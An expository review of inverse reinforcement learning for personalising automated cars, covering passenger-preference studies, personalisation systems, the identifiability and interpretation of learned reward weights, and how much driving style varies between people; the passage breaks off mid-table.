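Inverse reinforcement learning can recover how a person drives, but the owner of an automated car may want it to drive differently. Weights fitted to demonstrations, including those fitted separately to individual drivers in recorded traffic, describe how people drive, which a planner needs to know to predict other drivers. Using a person's weights to control their own automated car also assumes that they want to be driven the way they drive. Asking people comparison questions about how they want to be driven avoids this assumption.

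Suppose a person assigns a penalty of $a$ to each second of headway $h$, for lost time, and a penalty of $b\,e^{-h}$ to the risk from the car in front, the form that Huang, Wu and Lv used. The total, $ah + b\,e^{-h}$, is lowest at $h = \ln(b/a)$. Someone who keeps 1.2 seconds when driving therefore has a ratio $b/a$ of 3.3. If the same person would like 1.8 seconds as a passenger, the ratio should be 6.0. IRL would correctly find 3.3 from the person's driving, and the car would follow too closely for its owner. More demonstrations would make the estimate of 3.3 more precise without bringing it closer to 6.0.

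### Riding with one's own driving in disguise

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) used a driving simulator to test the assumption that people want an autonomous car to drive as they do. They first presented the study in 2017. The 15 participants were students with an average of about five and a half years of driving experience, and 12 of them were aged 18 to 24.

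Each participant first drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 driving tasks, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. They returned on a later date as passengers and experienced six of the tasks, combined into four tests, in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers had created the aggressive and defensive styles by demonstration.

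In a pilot, some participants recognised their own drive from quirks of the simulator's steering and brakes, which might have led them to favour it. Basu and colleagues therefore adjusted the controls and smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble on the expressway without changing the distances between cars. They kept the route and the traffic situations but changed the scenery and the other cars. They also shuffled the tasks and styles, and never used the phrase "driving style" with participants.

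To compare styles, the researchers calculated a defensiveness score. On the expressway, the score used distance and time headway, both while following a car and when changing lane. In one test it also used the gap to the car behind when moving back. At intersections, it used how early the driver braked, the approach speed and the speed in the turn. They put the features on a common scale across participants, reversed the sign of the speeds so that a higher value always meant more cautious driving, and averaged the features. The score is itself an equally weighted sum of hand-chosen features.

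### Which style people preferred

For each test, participants rated all four styles for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one test. On average, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the participant's own (p = 0.012). Basu and colleagues linked this to an earlier finding that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control.

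The other six participants must have given their own style a top rating on every test. Someone choosing at random among four styles would do that once in 256 attempts, or somewhat more often if ties are common. A copy of their own driving therefore evidently suited some people. The p-value also overstates the evidence, because the roughly 60 choices in the test came from only 15 people, and one person's choices probably resemble each other.

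Preferences also depended on the task (p = 0.01). The shift towards defensive driving was significant in only two of the four tests, and in one of the other two, people on average chose a style more aggressive than their own. The styles on offer partly explain this. The following table gives the scores of the two reference cars and the average shift if participants had chosen at random among the four styles. The calculation uses an assumed average participant score of zero, as the common scale implies.

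| Test | Aggressive car | Defensive car | Shift from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows; change lane and move back | −0.77 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| Follow a car and change lane | −0.89 | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| Stop at a light and turn left | −1.82 | 0.77 | −0.26 |
| Turn right on green | −1.49 | 0.72 | −0.19 |

In the first test, even the "defensive" car drove more aggressively than the average participant, so the shift toward aggressive driving is poor evidence of what people want. The significant shifts toward defensive driving came in the second and third tests. The third is more convincing because random choices would have moved the average toward aggressive driving.

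The task can affect how a person drives without changing their weights. Someone with fixed weights may keep a long gap to the car ahead on the expressway, where it adds little time, and turn briskly at an intersection, where hesitating means missing the light.

### The style people believed was theirs

People's beliefs about how they drove predicted their preferences much better than their actual driving did. Depending on the test, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they had rated as most like their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style. One of them, riding in a car that drove in their own style, said it left more room than they would have. Across the tests, the defensiveness of the preferred style correlated at 0.86 with that of the style people believed was theirs, while believed and actual style correlated at only 0.40.

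Basu and colleagues called the link between the driving style people believed was theirs and their actual style weak. Between a third and just over half of participants identified their own style, more than the quarter expected from guessing.

The researchers concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The results could also arise if people who like a ride then assume that it resembles their own driving. Participants rated both how much they liked the ride and how closely it resembled their driving during the same interview, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. An experiment could do so by falsely telling some passengers that the car is copying their driving and checking whether they like the ride more.

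The measure of actual style is also uncertain. It came from one drive in an unfamiliar simulator that gave no sense of motion, and several participants had trouble with the steering or brakes. On a scale from −3 to +3, the most common rating for similarity to everyday driving was +1. A gentle driver might have braked late in the simulator because they misjudged their speed, and would then be right to say that the recording didn't show how they usually drive.

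Basu and colleagues listed the lack of motion as a limitation. They also noted that they had reduced driving style to defensiveness, and that they had learned only which of four styles people liked best, which may not be the style those people really wanted.

### Later tests

*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) is the closest follow-up, run in a simulator that moves to reproduce a car's motion. Its model condenses a person's driving into three numbers, from which it predicts their speed, following distance, lane changes and score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. The researchers could make a more aggressive or more cautious version of anyone's style by changing the three numbers to raise or lower the predicted score.

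They trained the model on 30 people and tested it on 24 others, half of them from the general public. Each of the 24 drove on a simulated highway in light traffic, then rode with a driving style that copied their own, one that was 15 points more aggressive on a scale from 11 to 55, and one that was 15 points more cautious. A fourth ride was about as aggressive as their own driving but differed in other ways. This design avoids a weakness of the earlier study, which used the same reference cars for everyone and so did not always give participants both a more aggressive and a more cautious style than their own.

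More than 20% of participants preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. Conscientious people tended to rate the cautious version more highly. People who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive version as more competent and trustworthy than the copy, which contradicts earlier work in which aggressive drivers especially liked defensive cars. Schrum and colleagues treated these patterns as exploratory, and with 24 participants and many possible correlations, some could be due to chance.

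Participants also gave better ratings to rides that seemed more like their own driving, but the correlations were only 0.16 for trust, 0.27 for competence and 0.34 for intelligence. The earlier 0.86 concerned only the styles people ranked highest, so it is not directly comparable with these. The published table gives p = 0.001 for the trust correlation, but a correlation of 0.16 across 96 rides is too small to be significant, so either the correlation or the p-value is probably wrong.

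In *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023), 103 people read short descriptions of a road, the weather and the traffic, then stated how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to drive. On motorways, they would drive at 117.8 km/h on average and wanted the car to drive at 114.4 km/h. On secondary roads, the averages were 79.0 km/h for themselves and 76.2 km/h for the car. They wanted the car to slow down in rain and heavy traffic about as much as they would themselves.

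The gap depended on how much a person trusted automated cars, on a scale from 1 to 5:

$$\text{preferred speed} - \text{own speed} = -9.83 + 2.01 \times \text{trust}$$

People with the lowest trust wanted the car to drive about 8 km/h slower than they would, and people with the highest trust wanted almost the same speed, but trust explained only 15% of the variation. If trust causes the gap, owners might want the car to drive more like they do as they get used to it, but Delmas and colleagues did not follow anyone over time.

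Participants reported their own speeds, so the study compares how people want to be driven with how they believe they drive. The two were close, as Basu and colleagues would have predicted. Delmas and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies, most of which found that people prefer a car that drives as they do. One exception was older drivers, whose own driving had slowed with age and who preferred a faster, unfamiliar style.

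*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) tested steering styles in a simulator. Only some participants preferred a style like their own, and most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. Only 47% clearly noticed general differences between the styles, which may help explain why people struggle to identify their own. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing*, drivers preferred an automated system whose lane changes differed considerably from theirs. They probably preferred it because they did not have to intervene, so the result is weak evidence about which lane changes they prefer.

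None of these studies repeats the original experiment exactly. They all found that people often don't want a car to drive the way they do, but the direction of the difference varies between studies. A car maker therefore can't correct learned weights by adding the same amount of caution for everyone.

### Weights that change with the traffic

Basu, Yang and colleagues took the effect of the task as a reason to predict preferences from the driving context as well as from the person. The 2019 model of Basu, Bıyık and colleagues does this by switching between two sets of weights, for moods such as calm and hurried. With no prior reason to favour either mood, the probability that the person is now hurried is

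$$P(\text{hurried}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha \cdot f(\xi)}}$$

where $\xi$ is the stretch of driving they have just experienced, $f(\xi)$ is its features, and $\alpha$ is a further set of weights that describes what puts this person in a hurry.

Suppose $\alpha \cdot f(\xi)$ is 0 after a quiet stretch and 2 after another car has cut in. The probability that the person is hurried is then 50% after the quiet stretch and 88% after the cut-in. If a calm person lets the next car merge 80% of the time and a hurried person does so 20% of the time, the model predicts that this person will let the car merge 50% of the time after the quiet stretch and 27% of the time after the cut-in.

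The algorithm recovered both sets of weights from simulated people, even when their answers were inconsistent. It learned $\alpha$ more slowly, and some of these simulations ran for up to 2,000 questions. The real participants' starting model came from only 50 questions, so their near-identical pairs of weights are weak evidence that people's preferences stay the same in different traffic.

A designer can also make preferences depend on traffic without changing any weights, by adding features such as "close to another car just after a cut-in". This is easier to fit, but the designer has to guess in advance which events matter.

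### Four ways to set up a car for one person

Recent systems use different information about their users. *Driving Like Yourself* uses a person's driving history, while *Drive My Way* combines a personal profile with instructions in ordinary language. Lim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving via Optimal Control with Clearance Constraints from Questionnaires*, ask people what gaps they want. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, let the user set the weights during the drive. All four teams tested their systems only in simulation.

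| System | What the person provides | What it changes | People who judged the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Driving Like Yourself* | 20 short drives | Part of a neural network | 50 |
| *Drive My Way* | A profile and instructions | A neural network's driving, trained with adjusted rewards | 10 for resemblance, 5 for instructions |
| Lim and colleagues | Smallest acceptable gaps | Limits on the car's position | None |
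| Surmann and colleagues | Four weights | The balance between driving goals | None |

### Making the car resemble its owner

*Driving Like Yourself* introduced Person2Drive, a dataset of 55 hours of simulated driving by 50 people. Each person drove two one-kilometre routes eight times and two others twice. The researchers summarised the driving with ten indicators and scored the similarity of two sets of drives as $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is a statistical distance between them. Drives by the same person scored 0.941 on average, and drives by different people scored 0.681. The difference is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose the indicators that varied most between drivers.

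The researchers use their reward model, which calculates the ten indicators from a trajectory, to retrain the last part of a driving model so that its trajectories match the owner's indicators. This method does not learn weights on named features. It raised the average similarity between car and owner from 0.665 to 0.680. If the scores are comparable, the personalised car was still no more like its owner than another driver was.

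The researchers also compared their method with four alternatives. Their method scored highest, at 0.706, and IRL lowest, at 0.659. But the comparison favours their method, which trains directly on the indicators used to calculate the score.

*Drive My Way* recorded 30 people driving in 20 simulated scenarios and asked about their background and driving habits. Its model learns to match each person's written profile with their driving, so it can estimate a new person's style from their profile alone. To test the model, the study grouped people by their past driving and checked whether the car's driving fell into the group of the person it was driving for. It did on 11 of 12 routes for each of two people in the training data, and on 10 of 12 for each of two new people.

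These tests measure resemblance. If Basu, Yang and colleagues are right, a system could pass them perfectly and still disappoint many owners.

### Asking people what they want

Instructions let people ask for something other than their usual driving. In *Drive My Way*, an instruction changes the weighted reward for safety, efficiency and comfort. The safety term is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term falls as the car's speed moves away from a preferred speed, and the comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. A language model takes an instruction such as "I'm late for work" and a description of the scene, and proposes the three weights, the thresholds and the preferred speed. After experts review these proposals, *Drive My Way* uses the resulting rewards to train the driving model.

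Aggressive instructions produced an average speed of 7.7 metres per second and conservative ones 6.2. Aggressive driving completed 67.4% of routes, compared with 71.6% for conservative driving. In a version with fixed weights, the two speeds were almost the same (7.9 and 7.8). That version also fixed the preferred speed and varied only the thresholds for safety and comfort, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the preferred speed.

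Lim and colleagues' questionnaire describes encounters with another vehicle by that vehicle's size, relative speed, lane and position, and by what each vehicle is doing. The options allow up to 216 combinations. For each encounter, people state the smallest gap along the road that they would accept, in steps of five metres, or answer that they don't care.

The planner treats these answers as limits and uses the same cost weights for everyone. Someone who asks for a 20-metre gap should never get 18, however slow the car in front. With a weighted sum, the planner would accept a slightly smaller gap if that gained enough speed. Limits are easier to explain to an owner, but they can't express a preference such as "closer is acceptable if it saves a lot of time".

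In simulated traffic with 15-metre gaps, the planner always kept the stated gaps, mostly by staying in its lane at the speed of the traffic. Two planners without access to the answers kept them 52% and 57% of the time. With sample answers for a conservative and an aggressive driver, average speeds were 13.9 and 14.2 metres per second. The planner follows the answers, but people may not know what gap they want in metres, as the participant who thought their own gap was too large had misjudged the distance they chose.

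Surmann and colleagues avoid translating a person's preferences into weights by taking the weights directly as input. A planner that optimises a weighted sum can use new weights at any time, but a neural network that steers directly would normally need retraining. They therefore trained one network while varying the weights on speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness at random, so it learned to drive under any combination. A separate reward for safe driving and progress along the route stays the same for everyone.

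As intended, the network's average speed rose with the weight on speed, its jerk fell with the weight on comfort, and its acceleration rose with the weight on aggressiveness. It still drove poorly, completing only 57% of the route on average in tests that ignored traffic lights.

Surmann and colleagues sampled the weights in these tests rather than obtaining them from users. *Drive My Way* compares its method with a version of this approach that calculated each person's weights from their driving. With that version, the car's driving fell into the right group on only three to seven of 12 routes per person. A passenger could instead adjust the weights during a ride until the driving felt right, without giving a demonstration, but neither team tested this.

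### What the human judges were rating

In *Driving Like Yourself*, 50 people compared the personalised car with the original model and preferred the personalised one 76% of the time on one route and 72% on the other. Personalisation had also raised the car's general driving score from 58.2 to 70.1, so people may have preferred it because it drove better rather than because it drove like them. Comparing it with a car personalised for someone else would have separated these explanations.

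In *Drive My Way*, ten evaluators rated how closely the car's driving resembled recordings of its owner's driving. The average ratings for four owners were between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10. These ratings didn't measure whether the owners would have enjoyed the ride.

Five evaluators also watched clips of driving under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions. They scored each clip on how well it followed its instruction and on comfort, efficiency and perceived safety. All five rated *Drive My Way* above the two systems it was compared with. But in all four types of scenario and for all three systems, two evaluators scored the conservative clips highest, two the aggressive clips and one the neutral clips. If they had judged only how well the car followed instructions, the style each scored highest should have varied with the system and the scenario. The scores probably also reflect how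 each evaluator would like to be driven.

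## What a learned weight does and does not tell us

A weight is the reward per unit of a feature, so its size alone does not show how much a driver cares about that feature. Suppose a researcher fits the reward from the German motorway test to one driver and gets weights of 2 on lane centring, −100 on collision avoidance and −0.02 on the squared difference from the desired speed. With these formulas, it is closer to the truth to say that the driver cares more about lane position than about collisions, even though the collision weight is fifty times as large in magnitude. Comparing two of one driver's weights requires knowing how far each feature can change and whether the effects of the two features can be separated in the recordings. Comparing two drivers also requires an assumption about how consistently each of them chooses.

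### A weight depends on its feature's units

With a spread of 15 metres along the road and 1.4 metres across it, the collision feature peaks at about 0.0076, while the lane feature peaks at 1. A collision weight of −100 therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.76 at any moment, even if the two cars occupy the same spot. Drifting from the lane centre to the marking lowers the lane feature by 0.43, which reduces the reward by 0.86 at a lane weight of 2. Taken literally, these weights penalise drifting to the marking more than occupying the same spot as another car.

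The small peak comes from a factor that makes the total area under a bell curve equal 1. This factor has no purpose in a reward. If the designer dropped it, the same driver would get a collision weight of −0.76. If the designer kept it but measured distances in centimetres, the collision weight would be −1,000,000, while the lane weight would still be 2. Neither change affects the predictions, because the product of each weight and its feature stays the same.

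Units can affect the fit itself when a method limits the size of the weights. If the weight vector's length is at most 1, this collision feature can never lower the reward by more than 0.0076. Some of the driving studies avoided this problem by dividing each feature by a typical size before fitting.

### Larger weights or more consistent choices

Economists have long inferred preferences from series of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare their models with IRL and find that both give the probability of an action $a$ as

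$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')/\lambda}}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$, and $\lambda$ measures how random the choices are. Doubling every weight and $\lambda$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so doubling only the weights has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.

For example, if the reward for overtaking is 0.5 higher than for waiting and $\lambda$ is 1, the driver overtakes 62% of the time. A driver with doubled weights overtakes 73% of the time, and so does a driver with the original weights and a $\lambda$ of 0.5. We can't tell the last two drivers apart by collecting more data of the same kind.

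Most IRL studies set $\lambda$ to 1, so any difference in how consistently people choose affects the learned weights. A second driver with weights of 4 and −200 may care twice as much about everything as the first, or may choose more predictably. The ratio between the two weights is the same for both drivers, so a researcher can compare ratios across people. Comparing the sizes of the weights requires assuming that both people have the same $\lambda$.

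That assumption is often doubtful. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' version, people always take the best action, and their choices look random only because they respond to things the researcher can't observe. The same driver would then get smaller weights on a street full of unrecorded pedestrians than on an empty motorway. The form of a question matters too, since people in the pilot by Basu, Singhal and Dragan chose more consistently when they also had to give a reason.

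Some researchers may prefer to fix one weight for everyone, for instance by setting the weight on each second of delay to 1. Every other weight then becomes a ratio to the delay weight. But a driver who hardly minds delay will appear to care intensely about everything else.

### Two features that change together

Ratios are also unreliable when two features overlap. Suppose a driver in the outer lane can take one of five positions between the lane centre and the marking nearest the road edge. The table below shows how often the maximum-entropy model puts the car in each position under four pairs of weights, using the lane and boundary formulas from the German test.

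| Lane weight | Boundary weight | Centre | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m | Marking (2 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.6 | 31% | 31% | 21% | 11% | 5% |
| 4 | 0 | 34% | 29% | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| 2 | −1.8 | 35% | 28% | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| 0 | −3.6 | 36% | 27% | 19% | 12% | 7% |

The four drivers in these rows behave almost identically, even though they want very different things. The driver with weights of 4 and 0 likes the lane centre and ignores the road edge, while the driver with weights of 0 and −3.6 avoids the edge and ignores the centre. The driver in the top row even likes being near the edge, so a weight with the wrong sign doesn't necessarily mean that the driver behaves strangely.

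If the true weights are 4 and 0, using the weights in the top or bottom row instead lowers the average log-likelihood by only about 0.002 per choice. A researcher would need about 1,000 independent choices to rule out either row with 95% confidence. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so a minute of driving contains many fewer independent choices than frames.

The recordings determine the combined effect of the two features, but not how to divide it between them. In every row, the total penalty for drifting from the centre to the marking is between 1.67 and 1.76.

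Data from the other side of the lane, where the two features no longer overlap, would show which weights fit a driver. A driver with weights of 4 and 0 would be at the inside marking 0.18 times as often as at the centre, and one with weights of 0 and −3.6 about 1.4 times as often. A few such choices would be enough to tell the two apart, but the recording contains none if traffic in the next lane keeps everyone away from that marking.

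Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, give the general rule. The difference in reward between trajectories $A$ and $B$ is $w \cdot (f(A) - f(B))$. Suppose that some change in the weights, $u$, satisfies

$$u \cdot (f(A) - f(B)) = 0$$

for every pair of trajectories that the road allows. Then $w$ and $w + u$ lead to the same choices, however much data the researcher collects there. For example, every car that reaches the end of a one-kilometre road has covered one kilometre, so completed drives on that road can't reveal a weight on distance.

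### Many rewards for the same behaviour

The ambiguity is greater when the reward can be any function of the situation and the action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that leads to a given pattern of behaviour under the maximum-entropy model:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

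Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $T$ is the chance that this leads to situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ discounts the future slightly. Any choice of the numbers $v$ gives another reward function that fits perfectly.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions in each, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so the behaviour provides only $n(k-1)$ numbers and leaves $n$ undetermined.

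For example, suppose we add 5 points to the reward when a car enters the left lane and subtract 5 when it leaves. If we ignore discounting, every drive that starts and ends in the right lane has the same total reward as before. Drivers would behave the same way, but the new reward would appear to include a preference for moving left.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data do not remove this freedom. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as speed and steering, and adds that the reward can take any value where the demonstrator has no chance of going.

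*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that ambiguity in the reward does no harm if all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer for the intended use. This is usually true when predicting the same drivers on the same road, but often not when moving to a new environment. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the researcher uses $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ as the reward. This reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, but it includes the value of whatever came next on the old road, so its predictions can fail on a new one.

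*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows a stronger result. For any true reward, and any choice of values for actions whose results differ in the new environment, there is another reward that has those values and fits the training environment equally well. Braking has different results on ice than on a dry road, so dry-road driving alone doesn't limit the value that an unrestricted reward can give to braking on ice.

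Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three ways to choose behaviour for a new environment when many rewards fit the observed behaviour. A designer can pick one of those rewards and hope it is right, choose the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss, or aim for good results on average. They consider the first too optimistic and the second often too cautious, and they derive a formula for the average of a bounded set of fitting rewards. The driving planners described earlier mostly use the first approach, since they rely on a single fitted reward.

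A short feature list removes much of the ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reports that the reward is easier to identify when it is a weighted sum of fewer features, provided no feature is a combination of the others. This is an advantage of hand-chosen features over a neural network, but it comes from the designer's assumption that the list is right, and a missing feature still distorts the weights.

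### What a second environment adds

If we observe a driver in only one environment, we can't separate the reward they get now from the value of what happens next. Someone who brakes early may dislike being close to the car ahead, or may only dislike what that could lead to, such as a collision. Better road grip changes what could happen next but leaves any dislike of closeness itself the same.

Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two environments can be enough to determine the reward, except for an added constant, if the same reward applies in both and actions have sufficiently different results in each. Observing two people who share a reward but discount the future differently can also work. If the environments are too similar, small errors in the measured behaviour cause large errors in the reward. Comparing a road that has a wall beside the lane with one that has a wide hard shoulder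 would therefore do more to separate lane centring from boundary distance than adding a second motorway with the same lanes, which would add little.

Rolland and colleagues turned the condition into a test on a matrix that a researcher can calculate from the environments' dynamics and the feature list. They also found that no number of environments is enough if part of the situation changes on its own, as the weather does, and the reward is unrestricted, because the reward can then include any liking or dislike of that part. Drivers can't stop the rain, so disliking it doesn't affect how they drive. Recordings can therefore show that people slow down in the rain, but not how much they dislike the rain itself.

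Larian and colleagues used these ideas to choose environments. Their algorithm first picks the environments that rule out the most remaining weights, then the most useful demonstrations or comparisons within them. In one simulated task, an agent crosses a grid containing lava, and touching lava has by far the largest weight. The algorithm needed demonstrations from five or six layouts on average to learn rewards that worked almost perfectly on new layouts. Rewards learned from the same number of randomly chosen examples worked less well.

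Randomly chosen comparisons did badly because the two trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so the answers gave little information about the weight on lava, which was the largest. Recordings of ordinary traffic have the same problem with crashes, which they rarely include. The teacher in these simulations knew the true reward and never made a mistake, so the gains with real drivers would probably be smaller.

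Larian and colleagues also compared types of data. With five examples of each type, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each one implies that the chosen trajectory is better than many others. With unlimited data, comparisons did better, because they can also rank trajectories nobody would choose.

All these results assume that the person has the same reward everywhere. If people weigh features differently on a motorway and in a town, learning one set of weights from both sets of recordings produces a compromise that may fit neither.

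### Readings that hold up

A better way to compare features is to multiply each weight by a stated change in its feature. For the driver at the start of this section, this gives:

| Feature | Weight | Change in driving | Change in feature | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring | 2 | From the lane centre to the marking | −0.43 | 0.86 |
| Speed | −0.02 | From the desired speed to 5 m/s below it | 25 | 0.50 |
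| Collision avoidance | −100 | From 45 m to 15 m behind another car | 0.0045 | 0.45 |

For this driver, drifting to the marking therefore carries almost twice the penalty of closing the distance to 15 metres. This ratio is the same in any units and does not change if every weight is doubled.

When a weight is multiplied by how much its feature varies to judge the feature's importance, the variation should cover what the driver could have done, not just what the driver did. A driver who cares most about following distance will keep it almost constant, so multiplying its weight by the small observed variation would make it look unimportant.

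The same calculation gives trade-offs in physical units. Being on the marking carries the same penalty as driving 6.5 metres per second below the desired speed, since $0.02 \times 6.5^2$ is about 0.86. A drift of one metre carries the same penalty as driving 3.6 metres per second below it. The trade-off varies because both features are nonlinear, so a researcher has to say which change it refers to.

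Knox and colleagues suggested going further and putting every outcome in money, which would remove the need for weights. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million per statistical life that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020 to price small reductions in the risk of death. But Knox and colleagues also warned that adding up outcomes can itself be a mistake. They would much rather use a taxi service that cancels half its trips than one that always stops halfway, although both make the same average progress.

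Every learned weight needs a margin of error. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL on real-world problems, including driving, has generally produced a single estimate of the reward. Their method instead produces a probability distribution over rewards, and they tested it on tasks that included a simulated highway.

In the lane and boundary example, suppose the true weights are 4 for the lane feature and 0 for the boundary feature, and the researcher has 1,000 independent choices. With the lane feature alone, the 95% interval for its weight is about 3.5 to 4.5. With both features in the model, the interval widens to about 0 to 8, but the combined cost of drifting to the marking is still 1.7, give or take 0.2. Publishing only the two weights would hide both their uncertainty and the precise estimate of the combined cost.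 A ratio of the two weights would be worthless because the boundary weight could be zero.

A researcher can also change one weight and see how the driving changes. With a lane weight of 4 and no boundary weight, halving the lane weight raises the share of time at the marking from 6% to 11%. With a lane weight of 2 and a boundary weight of −1.8, halving the lane weight raises it only to 9%, because the boundary feature still keeps the car away from the marking. The test therefore measures a weight's effect in combination with the other weights. A single small change can mislead if the planner always picks the best trajectory, because the driving may not change at all until the weight passes some threshold, and then switch to a different manoeuvre.

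### What a reward implies about crashes

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for reward functions. Four can reveal a definite flaw: whether the reward includes hints about how to drive, whether it ranks trajectories as people would, how much risk it makes acceptable, and whether a car can exploit a loophole, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress. The other four look for warning signs: missing features, overlapping features, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task. Their example of overlap is a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. Fitting a learned reward would instead split the penalty for the damage between the two features, with the same ambiguity as in the lane example.

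The check on risk is the break-even comparison with a parked car. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a trip. One of the reward functions they reviewed was for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 point for getting across, takes away 10 for a collision, and takes away 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimated totals of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash halfway, and −1 for staying still until time runs out. The break-even point is then $p = 0.835$, or about one crash in every six attempts. To accept only one crash per 100,000 successful crossings, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

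Knox and colleagues recommended using their checks on learned rewards too. They saw no obvious way to tell whether a learned reward is right without already knowing the true one, and considered it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly in a task as dangerous as driving.

The weights learned for the driver at the start of this section fail the check on risk. The penalty at each moment is 0.76 for complete overlap with another car and 0.50 for driving 5 metres per second too slowly. One second of complete overlap therefore carries about the same penalty as a second and a half of driving that slowly.

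Raising the collision weight doesn't solve the problem. For one second of overlap to carry the same penalty as an hour of slow driving, the weight would have to be about −240,000. Following another car at 45 metres would then carry a penalty of 20 at each moment, 40 times the penalty for driving slowly, so the car would hardly ever follow anyone. The formula ties the penalty for a crash to the penalty for ordinary closeness, and drivers who never crash provide evidence only about the penalty for closeness. A planner therefore needs a separate term or a fixed limit for crashes, which the designer has to set with little help from the recordings.

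## Which features vary most between people

No experiment so far has compared all the usual features on the same people. The best evidence of differences between people is for headway, and most of it comes from measuring how they drive, not from fitted weights. Weights on lane centring were nearly identical across people in one experiment but varied widely in another. Most people's weights on collision avoidance look similar, but few experiments could test this well because people seldom crash.

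One person's driving also varies from trip to trip, so a difference between two people means little unless it is large compared with the differences between each person's trips.

### Two drivers and six trips

Suppose a researcher fits a collision weight to each of three trips by two drivers, ignoring the minus signs. Driver A's weights are 2, 4 and 6, and driver B's are 3, 5 and 7. The averages are 4 and 5, so B seems to mind collisions more. But each driver's trips have a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error of the difference between the averages is

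$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{3} + \frac{2^2}{3}} = 1.63$$

The difference of 1 is 0.61 standard errors. If the two drivers were identical, a difference at least this large would appear in 57% of such experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from −3.5 to 5.5, so either driver could have the higher weight. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1, the researcher would need about 64 trips from each driver.

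If the drivers were more consistent, their weights might be 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 for A, and 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 for B. The averages would still differ by 1, but identical drivers would produce such a difference only about 0.4% of the time.

With many drivers, researchers usually calculate how much of the total variance lies between people:

$$\text{share between people} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

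A share of 0.6 means that two trips by the same person have a correlation of 0.6. In the first example, the estimated share is zero because the trips vary so much that three-trip averages would typically differ by more than 1 even if the drivers were identical.

The fitting procedure can also add variation. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports 15 fits to the same traffic data from random starting points. With one of the methods, the weights for one car fell into two clusters, one emphasising safety and the other progress. Since the car's driving was the same in every fit, a researcher who fitted each car's weights only once could have mistaken the two clusters for two kinds of driver.

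### How much of a headway is personal

In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to drive a simulated motorway up to four times each, wearing a virtual-reality headset. After allowing for the experimental conditions, differences between people accounted for 62% of the variance in average headway, 57% in the share of following time at headways below 1.5 seconds, and 56% in travel time through sections of the motorway, which reflects speed.

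The personal share was much smaller when they used a standard car-following model to estimate the headway each driver wanted in 487 stretches of close following. Differences between people accounted for only 16% of the variance in desired headway, differences between drives by the same person for 29%, and differences between stretches of the same drive for 55%. Some stretches lasted only 15 seconds, so part of the 55% is estimation error. Average headway also includes looser following, and people may differ more in how often they follow closely than in the gap they keep when they do.

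These shares matter for IRL studies that fit weights to a single recording of each driver. If a researcher averages the desired headway over more stretches of one drive, the 55% shrinks but the 29% does not:

| Data from each driver | Share of variance between people |
|---|---|
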